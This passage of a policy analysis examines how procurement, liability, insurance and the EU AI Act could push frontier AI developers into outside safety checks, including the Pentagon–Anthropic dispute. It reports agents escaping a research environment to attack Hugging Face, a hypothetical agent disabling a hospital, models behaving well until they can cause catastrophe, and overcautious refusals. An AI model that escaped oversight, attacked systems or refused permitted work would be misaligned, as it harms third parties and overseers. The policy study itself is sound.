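Tillipman describes three ways a voluntary assessment could become a condition of federal business. Congress could require it by statute, as it did for accessible technology. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products conformed, and other large buyers began asking for the same documents. Many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial ones, so the rule also changed products the government never bought.

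A president can also act without Congress. After an executive order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issues instructions to agencies. Officials then amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for federal purchasing, or authorise departures from it for certain kinds of contract. Interim guidance can take effect before the rulebook changes.

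The least visible option is to work through individual contracts. An agency can make participation in government testing one of the criteria for judging bids, or a contracting officer can consider it when deciding whether a bidder is capable of doing the work. Neither requires a new law or regulation. Participation in the testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 could become compulsory for suppliers in this way, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

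However the condition is introduced, it can be either a floor, which every bidder must meet, or a discriminator, which gives bidders who meet it an advantage in scoring. Suppose an agency awards up to 90 points for price and quality and 10 for a completed safety assessment. An assessed product with 75 points for price and quality would score 85, beating an unassessed product with 84 but losing to one with 88. A discriminator therefore puts little pressure on a developer whose model is far better than the alternatives, while a floor would exclude that developer if it declined the assessment.

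Tillipman thinks that the discriminator is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate, and that it may later become a minimum requirement. That seems right for closely matched rivals, such as several of the leading American developers.

The June framework makes purchasing rules less open because the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models need special handling. A company that loses a contract could challenge the published bidding terms, but might not be able to challenge the classified benchmark behind them. Tillipman would keep threat details classified but have CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside assessors to apply it.

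### Two precedents: FedRAMP and CMMC

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, began in 2011 as OMB guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services. It gives agencies a common security baseline, so each one does not have to repeat the whole analysis. Approval soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022.

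At least one frontier developer, Anthropic, has gone through government vetting. Its model Claude received FedRAMP authorisation in June 2025 for the most demanding category of unclassified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. This is good evidence that a government customer can get an AI company to accept outside checks. But FedRAMP assesses how securely a service handles government data, so a service could pass even if its model would help with a cyberattack.

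The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how long it can take to introduce outside checks. The programme grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information, and in 2024 the Pentagon issued the rule that launched it. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and contractors assess themselves against them every year. Level 2 has 110 requirements. According to the website of the Pentagon's chief information officer, contractors under one version of Level 2 assess themselves every three years and affirm each year that they still comply.

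BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* explains that a self-assessed score of 88 out of 110 is enough for conditional status. Pentagon contracts were due to start requiring certification by an outside assessor on 10 November 2026, but on 13 July the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy announced that the Pentagon had suspended this phase to review its costs. The law firm PilieroMazza, which represents contractors, says it helped to win the suspension. In August the compliance company Secureframe reminded contractors that they still had to protect defence information, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and affirm their compliance every year.

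By February 2026, assessors had issued 896 final Level 2 certificates and 36 conditional ones, and another 110 assessments were under way, according to Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*. The website Pacific CMMC Intelligence estimates that about 76,000 organisations will eventually need certification. If that is roughly right, little more than 1% of them had a certificate by then.

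Most contractors covered by the programme therefore still vouch for their own security. A self-assessment can omit problems the contractor didn't look for or doesn't want to admit, and an inflated score may be discovered only after a breach or through a whistleblower. Pacific CMMC Intelligence also reports that the Justice Department recovered $52 million in cybersecurity settlements under the False Claims Act in its last fiscal year. So the government had reason to think some contractors' assurances were false, but the total does not show how common false assurances are.

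An AI clause requiring outside audits could run into the same shortage of assessors, though it would have far fewer companies to cover.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that success depended on a capable institution in charge, adequate requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, compliance was lower and security gaps were more frequent. By that standard, CMMC's weak point is currently verification.

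The RAND study also sketches a version of FedRAMP for AI developers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, would authorise a developer after a review by an outside assessor and could later revoke the authorisation. Mitch and colleagues rate this option medium for security, likelihood of compliance and burden on industry. They rate mandatory standards for all high-risk developers high for security and likelihood of compliance, but also as the most burdensome option. The purchasing option scores lower because it covers only companies that choose to sell to the government, and very strict requirements might deter some of them.

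### What federal AI contracts require now

The AI clause that Tillipman describes in most detail implements Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and is unrelated to dangerous capabilities. OMB followed the order with a memorandum on "Unbiased AI Principles", which the Department of Energy turned into a contract clause in 2026. The department treats compliance as material to a company's eligibility for contracts and payment, which makes a false assurance easier to pursue under the False Claims Act. The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, and a breach can end the contract.

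The OMB policy covers the whole government, but agencies write it into their own contracts. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use". A presidential memorandum in June directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. This includes contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors.

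These rules show that the government can attach AI conditions to contracts quickly and extend them far down the supply chain. But none of them requires a developer to show that its model is safe. An agency that wanted such a requirement could adapt the Energy Department's clause to cover model safety.

A March 2026 agreement between CAISI and GSA comes closer to assurance. In this memorandum of understanding, CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform on which federal agencies test and adopt AI. Most purchasing teams could not judge a frontier model's hacking ability themselves, so they have good reason to rely on a central assessment. Tillipman expects a completed government evaluation to influence buyers even where no solicitation requires one. A developer that takes part therefore gets a credential that it and its customers can cite.

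Some members of Congress want to use contracts to exclude Chinese developers. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese AI models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their examples of American companies using such models included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

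One advantage of such a ban over a flow-down clause is that it would bind the contractor that uses the model, so it would work even when the contractor had downloaded the weights for free. But it would not bring any Chinese developer into voluntary assurance. A developer that passed every test would still be barred, so it would have less reason to take the tests. Companies could also keep using the models in work unconnected with the government.

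### Which outsiders purchasing rules miss

Developers with no public-sector customers, direct or indirect, and companies that use their models only internally lose nothing when an agency changes its purchasing terms. The terms also don't apply to private users of open-weight models unless those users do federal work, and even then a contract may cover only the tools they use for that work.

Section 508 suggests that purchasing rules could have wider effects, since vendors changed their commercial products to suit the government. AI developers may find it easier to keep their government and commercial products separate. Anthropic, for instance, has supplied national-security agencies with dedicated models called Claude Gov, which have their own safeguards and usage rules. If a purchasing rule applied only to the government version, the developer could have that version assessed and leave its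 public products unchanged. An agency could prevent this by requiring an assessment of all the developer's frontier models, but that would make selling to the government more burdensome, and some developers might decide not to do it.

The government also has less bargaining power when it badly wants a particular model. In April 2026, weeks after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, White House officials were discussing working with the company on its new Mythos model. The National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying it, according to news reports cited in the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An outsider with a model in equal demand could probably negotiate its way out of an assessment requirement.

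### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Trump's order came out of a dispute over which uses a supplier may refuse. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without restrictions.

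Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. That day GSA suspended the company's models on USAi, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. Other agencies followed within a week, and State Department staff were told to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor too. The government took only days to shut out a supplier, though it has spent years trying to introduce outside checks through CMMC.

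Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum, arguing that a vendor which claims a say over military operations is itself a danger. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a conflict, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected to the company's conduct in the press and to what he described as its demand for an approval role in operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department on narrower grounds. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that commanders should not have to accept.

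Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, so the two restrictions existed only in the contract.

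That evidence badly weakens the sabotage argument, but it does less to address the concern that a model's training might make it refuse a task. The government cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

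| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | The Pentagon could reasonably decide that it was |
| Did the government retaliate for criticism? | Yes | No |

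In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. Lin noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "I think we are very close here". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked, but found the wider penalties illegal. When the ruling came out, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

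The ruling left the designation under the 2018 Act in place. Michael said in September that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). The D.C. Circuit then upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

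The central legal question was whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 Act covers a supplier that would "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority read "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress meant deliberately deceptive and subversive acts. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the department considers unreasonable. This account comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, but its concern about ordinary licence terms follows directly from the majority's definition.

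Even so, the designation is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Lin found nothing in Section 3252 that lets the Pentagon order all its contractors to stop dealing with a company. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers conceded in that case that contractors could use Claude for other work, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system. After the first rulings in each court in the spring, MeriTalk likewise described Claude as barred from contractors' Pentagon work but allowed elsewhere. A government that wanted to use its contractors to isolate an outsider completely would probably need a new law.

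The commercial damage can spread further than the legal ban. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, while the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It gave that figure in a lawsuit, where it had reason to stress its losses. But some customers would plausibly drop a supplier the government had called a security risk without waiting for lawyers to work out what the label covered.

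The episode has mixed effects on voluntary assurance. Tillipman suggests that other developers saw the consequences of Anthropic's defiance, which helps explain why they welcomed the government's testing framework a few months later. The same pressure could discourage safety measures that restrict what customers may do. If the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use, a developer that had promised in a voluntary code never to allow a particular use would have to break the promise or risk losing the contract. If it kept the promise, it might also face a designation under the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

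On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

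## Can liability and insurance make staying outside costly?

A developer can avoid government purchasing rules by not taking government work, but people harmed by its AI can still sue, even if they never used its products and the developer never joined a pledge. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to take precautions, and perhaps to have an outsider check them. How strong that reason is depends on how likely a plaintiff is to win and how much money a court could then collect.

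### How courts use standards that a developer never adopted

Most American claims for accidental harm rest on negligence. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Legislators have written little about what reasonable care means for a company that trains frontier models, so courts will look to other guides, including custom, which is what companies in the same business ordinarily do.

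Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital's lawyers show that most frontier developers have pledged to have outsiders check such tests, and that most have done so. The defendant never signed the pledge and broke no law by refusing. But the other companies' practice is evidence that the precaution was well known and affordable, and a jury may infer that a careful company would have taken it. The defendant can reply that its own checks were just as good.

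Industry custom does not decide a case by itself. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about two tugs that lost coal barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Keeping a weak pledge therefore gives a company only limited protection. A signatory of the September accord that paid for a superficial audit could still be held liable.

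In a 1947 case, Hand expressed this reasoning as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By this test, a developer should buy a $600,000 audit that removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss, because the audit would prevent an expected loss of $1 million.

Custom is hard to prove while a practice is new. Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025 that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, so a developer that declined to take part could truthfully say that thorough audits were not customary. That argument will weaken if all six signatories of the accord hire auditors.

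Courts also hesitate to hold a company liable to strangers for someone else's crime. OpenAI relies on this reluctance in a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Proving that the missing check made a difference

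Even a careless developer can win a lawsuit if the plaintiff cannot show that carelessness caused the harm. Suppose outside audits prevent half of a certain kind of accident. Of every 100 such accidents at companies without audits, about 50 would have happened even with audits. A civil plaintiff must show a probability above 50% that the lack of an audit caused the accident, so a plaintiff with only this statistic would lose. If audits prevented 60% of accidents, the same plaintiff could win.

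In practice, the plaintiff would look for more specific evidence, such as whether an engineer reported the weakness, whether an auditor would have tested the part that failed, and whether the company would have fixed it in time. American courts can order a defendant to hand over internal records on these points, which gives a plaintiff much better access than an uninvited tester has. But the plaintiff gets this access only after the harm, and a company that never looked for a weakness may have no record of it.

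Misuse cases are harder still. A criminal may have used several models, or could have got the same help from another developer's model. If investigators cannot tell which model wrote the malicious code, the plaintiff may not know whom to sue.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the suits against OpenAI

Causation is unusually clear in the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI's own agents carried it out. The attack lasted about two and a half days in July 2026 and involved hundreds of agents that should have stayed inside a research environment, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company.

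California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed this complaint in San Francisco on 16 November. It relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment they could exploit, without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports the accusation that OpenAI answered subpoenas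 with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The claim about being singled out resembles a defence based on industry custom and has the same weakness as the tug owners' defence. It may also help California, since a risk that every lab had identified is easier to call foreseeable.

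Because Bonta chose a public nuisance claim, the state does not have to add up each victim's losses, which Amodei thought were minimal in this case. But courts disagree about how broadly such claims apply. A California appeals court accepted one against lead paint makers in 2017, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021.

OpenAI takes part in voluntary assurance, but its membership gives it little help here. If anything, its public assurances gave California material for the claim that it misled people. A developer that had promised nothing would be less exposed to that claim, although California could still sue it over dangerous testing. Lawyers may therefore advise their clients to promise less.

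Florida sued first, on 1 June, before the break-in. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation from five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

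On 28 September Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. It also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. The state argues that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

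If the court agreed, one developer would have to accept outside checks that its rivals could still decline. A state trial judge would also have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail, which specialists have not settled. Neither state's case has gone to trial. At least eight states are also suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, Boone reports, so the company has good reason to want legal protection.

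### Safe harbours in California and Connecticut

A safe harbour gives developers that meet a recognised standard some protection from liability. The strongest form is immunity from certain claims. In weaker forms, the court presumes a certified developer acted properly unless the plaintiff proves otherwise, or only lets the jury consider the certificate.

California's SB 813 proposed a strong incentive to take part by offering certified developers a shield against tort claims, the civil claims for harm that include negligence. Private bodies called independent verification organisations, accredited by the state's attorney general, would have set safety standards and certified developers that met them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) notes that the bill failed in the 2026 session. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, also objects that the shield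 rewards a company only for doing what earns the certificate.

Connecticut passed a milder version in May 2026. The state's consumer protection department will run a pilot with up to five verification organisations, and a research institute will evaluate it, according to a Connecticut General Assembly bill analysis (2026). Developers can choose whether to take part. Weil describes the certificate as helping developers in court without fully protecting them.

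It is doubtful how much this would help. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, written for the state's business lobby, criticises the rule that bars the attorney general and state agencies from considering verification evidence in enforcement actions. A certificate would therefore not help a company facing a suit like California's. There is a good reason for the restriction, which stops a private certifier from limiting the state's power to enforce the law, but it makes the pilot less attractive to the companies with the most to fear from state officials. The same act creates a voluntary safe harbour for businesses that use AI. Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as a presumption of compliance with consumer protection and privacy laws, plus at least 10 days to correct a violation before enforcement.

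Such offers appeal mainly to developers that expect to be sued and have money to lose. If a certificate lowers a developer's chance of losing a major lawsuit from 50% to 30%, its yearly value is the chance of such a lawsuit that year, multiplied by the 20-point reduction and by the amount a plaintiff could collect.

| Developer | Yearly chance of a major suit | Collectable amount | Yearly value of the certificate |
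|---|---|---|---|
| Large domestic company | 10% | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Start-up with few assets | 10% | $50 million | $1 million |
| Company that uses its models only internally | 1% | $5 billion | $10 million |
| Foreign developer with no assets in the country | 10% | $0 | $0 |

If certification costs $20 million a year, including staff time and delay, only the large domestic company has a financial reason to join. The figures are invented, but no realistic figures would make the certificate valuable to a developer that plaintiffs cannot recover damages from.

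Among companies with similar assets, a safe harbour appeals most to those that expect the most lawsuits, which may not be the most careful. If the certifier is strict, this helps, because the scheme attracts companies that need to improve. A lenient certifier would give those companies legal cover, much as Responsible Care may have given cover to dirtier chemical firms.

### When a company cannot pay for the harm

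A company cannot pay more in damages than its assets are worth. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that when a possible harm is larger than a company's assets, the company treats it as if it were only as large as those assets, and so takes too little care.

Suppose assurance costs a developer $200 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls by $500 million, from $1 billion to $500 million, so by Hand's test the developer should pay for assurance. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected liability falls by only $100 million, from $200 million to $100 million. Assurance would cost the developer more than it saves, so it declines.

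This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a careful company pays nothing, so assurance can remove all of its expected liability.

| Assets a court can collect | Saving from assurance under strict liability | Saving from assurance under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
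| $40 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |

The developer needs $40 billion of assets to break even on its $200 million under strict liability, but only $20 billion under negligence. A complete safe harbour would have the same effect as the negligence rule, which is the best argument for offering one. However, the negligence figure assumes that courts accept assurance as sufficient care and that plaintiffs can prove causation. Here assurance prevents exactly half of the accidents, so a plaintiff could not prove causation from that statistic alone, and a developer without assurance might also pay nothing.

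Google and Microsoft could pay for a $100 billion harm, so the problem in this example applies mainly to smaller companies, but for larger harms it applies to every company. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Halving a 0.01% chance of a loss that size would be worth $800 million to society, but only $25 million to a company with $500 billion in assets.

Weil would address part of the problem by awarding punitive damages after a near miss, such as an escape that did little harm but could have done a great deal. In the example above, the $20 billion developer would leave $80 billion of the damages from a catastrophe unpaid. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected unpaid amount is $800 million. Suppose the developer also has a 10% chance of a near miss. If courts added $8 billion to the damages for a near miss, the developer's expected payment would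 rise by $800 million, which closes the gap. If assurance halved both risks, it would then reduce the developer's expected payments by $500 million, the same amount by which it would reduce society's expected losses.

The arithmetic is sound, but the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. An $8 billion award for an incident that caused very little harm would far exceed that ratio, so Weil's idea would probably need a new law, which might itself be struck down.

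### Product liability, importers and foreign developers

Product liability eases this burden, because plaintiffs must prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the plaintiff has shown to be likely.

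These presumptions deal with much of the causation problem, and they make it expensive for an outsider to withhold its records after an accident. But the directive compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face could not have used it. It covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for work. The directive also does not cover a model that never leaves an American laboratory, because nobody has placed it on the European market.

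The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. A foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering its system there.

That last provision addresses the first of several obstacles to suing a foreign company. An American court has authority over a foreign defendant only if it has enough connection to the place where the court sits. Selling subscriptions to Americans may be enough, but publishing model weights on a website that Americans can visit may not. The plaintiff must then deliver the legal papers, which for a defendant in China normally means sending them through a Chinese government office under an international convention. This can take months.

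A plaintiff who overcomes these obstacles still has to collect the money. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments, so the plaintiff would look first for bank accounts, subsidiaries or customer payments in the United States. A company with none of these could ignore the judgment. An agent who accepts legal papers does not solve this, because the agent need not have any money.

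The European directive goes further by making someone inside the Union liable. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If the claimant cannot identify a liable business in the Union, a distributor can be liable unless it names its own supplier or another responsible business within a month. A European company that builds a Chinese model into its own product is the manufacturer of that product, so it is also liable for defects in the model. Such companies have a reason to demand evidence from the Chinese developer or choose another model, as federal contractors do when they must pass a condition down to their suppliers.

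Open-weight models make this chain easy to break. A user who downloads the weights directly needs no importer or distributor. If that user removes the safeguards and causes harm, the publisher can argue that the user's changes caused it. In a negligence case, the claimant could reply that the publisher should have foreseen those changes. Published tests showing how easily people can get past GLM-5.3's safeguards would be useful evidence. Courts have not settled the limits of this argument.

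Under the European directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes its manufacturer for liability purposes. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity. A hobbyist would clearly benefit. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service has a weaker claim to the exemption, but lawyers will dispute where it ends.

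### How insurers could require audits, and why many are leaving

Liability insurance moves the cost of a judgment against a company to an insurer, which then has its own reasons to want precautions. Before selling a policy, the insurer asks how the company operates and may send an inspector. It charges riskier companies more, and it can make cover conditional on an annual audit or on fixing a weakness. A company that refuses these conditions pays a higher premium or gets no policy.

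In the earlier example, a policy that covered the full $100 billion would cost $1 billion a year without assurance and $500 million with it, before the insurer's expenses and profit. The developer would save $500 million by spending $200 million, so it would buy the assurance even though it has only $20 billion of its own.

Nobody sells a policy of that size. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, specialist AI policies cover at most $25–50 million per customer, and OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. In the example, assurance would lower the expected claims on a $300 million policy by $1.5 million, which is far less than the assurance costs.

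Ordinary business policies are becoming less useful too. Many older policies cover AI losses only because they do not exclude them. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers asked in 2026 to add AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to figures that CSIS takes partly from The Information. CSIS gives three main reasons for the exclusions. Insurers do not know how often losses will occur or how large they could get, and they cannot see which models a customer runs or whether its controls exist. One faulty model could also cause losses at thousands of companies at once, so an insurer could not rely on premiums from unaffected customers to cover the claims.

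These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, and they could either encourage or discourage assurance. A company that must bear its own AI losses has more reason to ask its supplier for an audit. But excluding all AI, which CSIS describes as "regulating by withdrawal", doesn't reward careful developers, because a business loses its cover whether or not the model it uses has been audited.

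A few insurers are trying to assess AI risks. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance, and Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI. CSIS wants the government to collect data on AI incidents, prepare to share catastrophic losses with insurers, and license independent verifiers whose reports insurers could use.

### Who should choose the certifier?

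That last proposal answers the main objection to the Connecticut model. If developers choose and pay their own certifiers, a certifier that fails too many of them will lose business. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities shopped for favourable ratings. Competition between certifiers may reward the most lenient ones, although supporters expect it to raise quality.

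Supporters reply that the state can revoke a lenient certifier's licence. Weil answers that spotting leniency takes the same technical expertise that the government was supposed to lack, and that if it had this expertise, it would have less need of private certifiers. This slightly overstates the problem, because a small public office could repeat a sample of audits, as the American regulator of company auditors does, without enough staff to audit every developer. But the office would need funding and protection from political pressure, and Connecticut's pilot will not show whether a state would provide them once certificates are worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

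Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, the private American body whose mark appears on billions of products. Weil notes that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when it was wrong. Manufacturers pay its fees today, but their customers want strict tests because they are usually the people a faulty toaster would burn. An AI agent that breaks into another company's network may harm neither the developer nor its customer, so the customer may have less reason to want strict tests.

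Weil therefore proposes that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and leave verification to the insurers. An insurer could still hire an independent firm to assess the developer, but that firm would answer to a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year, and the insurer would reassess the price in response to a new frontier training run or a decision to publish weights. The policy could include models that a company uses only internally, which the European directive does not cover.

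The proposal depends on making insurance compulsory. As Shavell also recognised, a company that cannot pay for a catastrophe has little reason to buy insurance against it, because the policy would mostly protect other people. Weil reports that some developers have bought cover for their agents, but they do not have the same reason to insure against the largest harms.

An insurer has the same problem with losses that exceed its policy limit or would bankrupt it. Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect extreme, improbable catastrophes, and that an insurer has no more at stake in them than a paid auditor. He suggests requiring insurers to disclose their assessments, holding them accountable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of those risks. He also argues that better containment and protection against model theft reduce both small and large harms. That is probably true of the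 failures at Hugging Face, but less obviously so of a model that behaves well until it has the chance to cause a catastrophe.

He also suggests giving developers a financial stake in how careful the others are. After an accident at an American nuclear plant, the operators of all the other plants may have to contribute to the compensation. Suppose ten AI developers with $20 billion each shared losses in this way. If one caused the $100 billion harm, it would lose its $20 billion and each of the other nine would pay about $8.9 billion. Assurance would still save that developer only $100 million in expected costs, but it would save the other nine $400 million between them. They could afford to pay for its $200 million assurance themselves, or they could press the government to require it.

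None of this works on a developer that the insurance law cannot reach. A Chinese company that publishes weights would not hold an American policy or pay into an American pool. Insurers might still reach it through its users. CSIS notes that in 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly every major oil port requires such insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a business that runs an unassessed model, even one the business downloaded for free. But to enforce that condition, the insurer would have to know which models its customers run, and CSIS says insurers lack this information.

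## What changes when the law stands behind a voluntary code?

Lawsuits and insurance premiums make refusal expensive, but a developer that can afford them can still refuse. A statute can remove that option. The European Union backs its voluntary GPAI Code with the EU AI Act, whose binding duties apply to developers whether or not they sign the code.

### The EU's two routes to compliance

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples include offering the model through a programming interface, posting it in a public repository and building it into a chatbot on a website.

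*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives every such provider four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and it must publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

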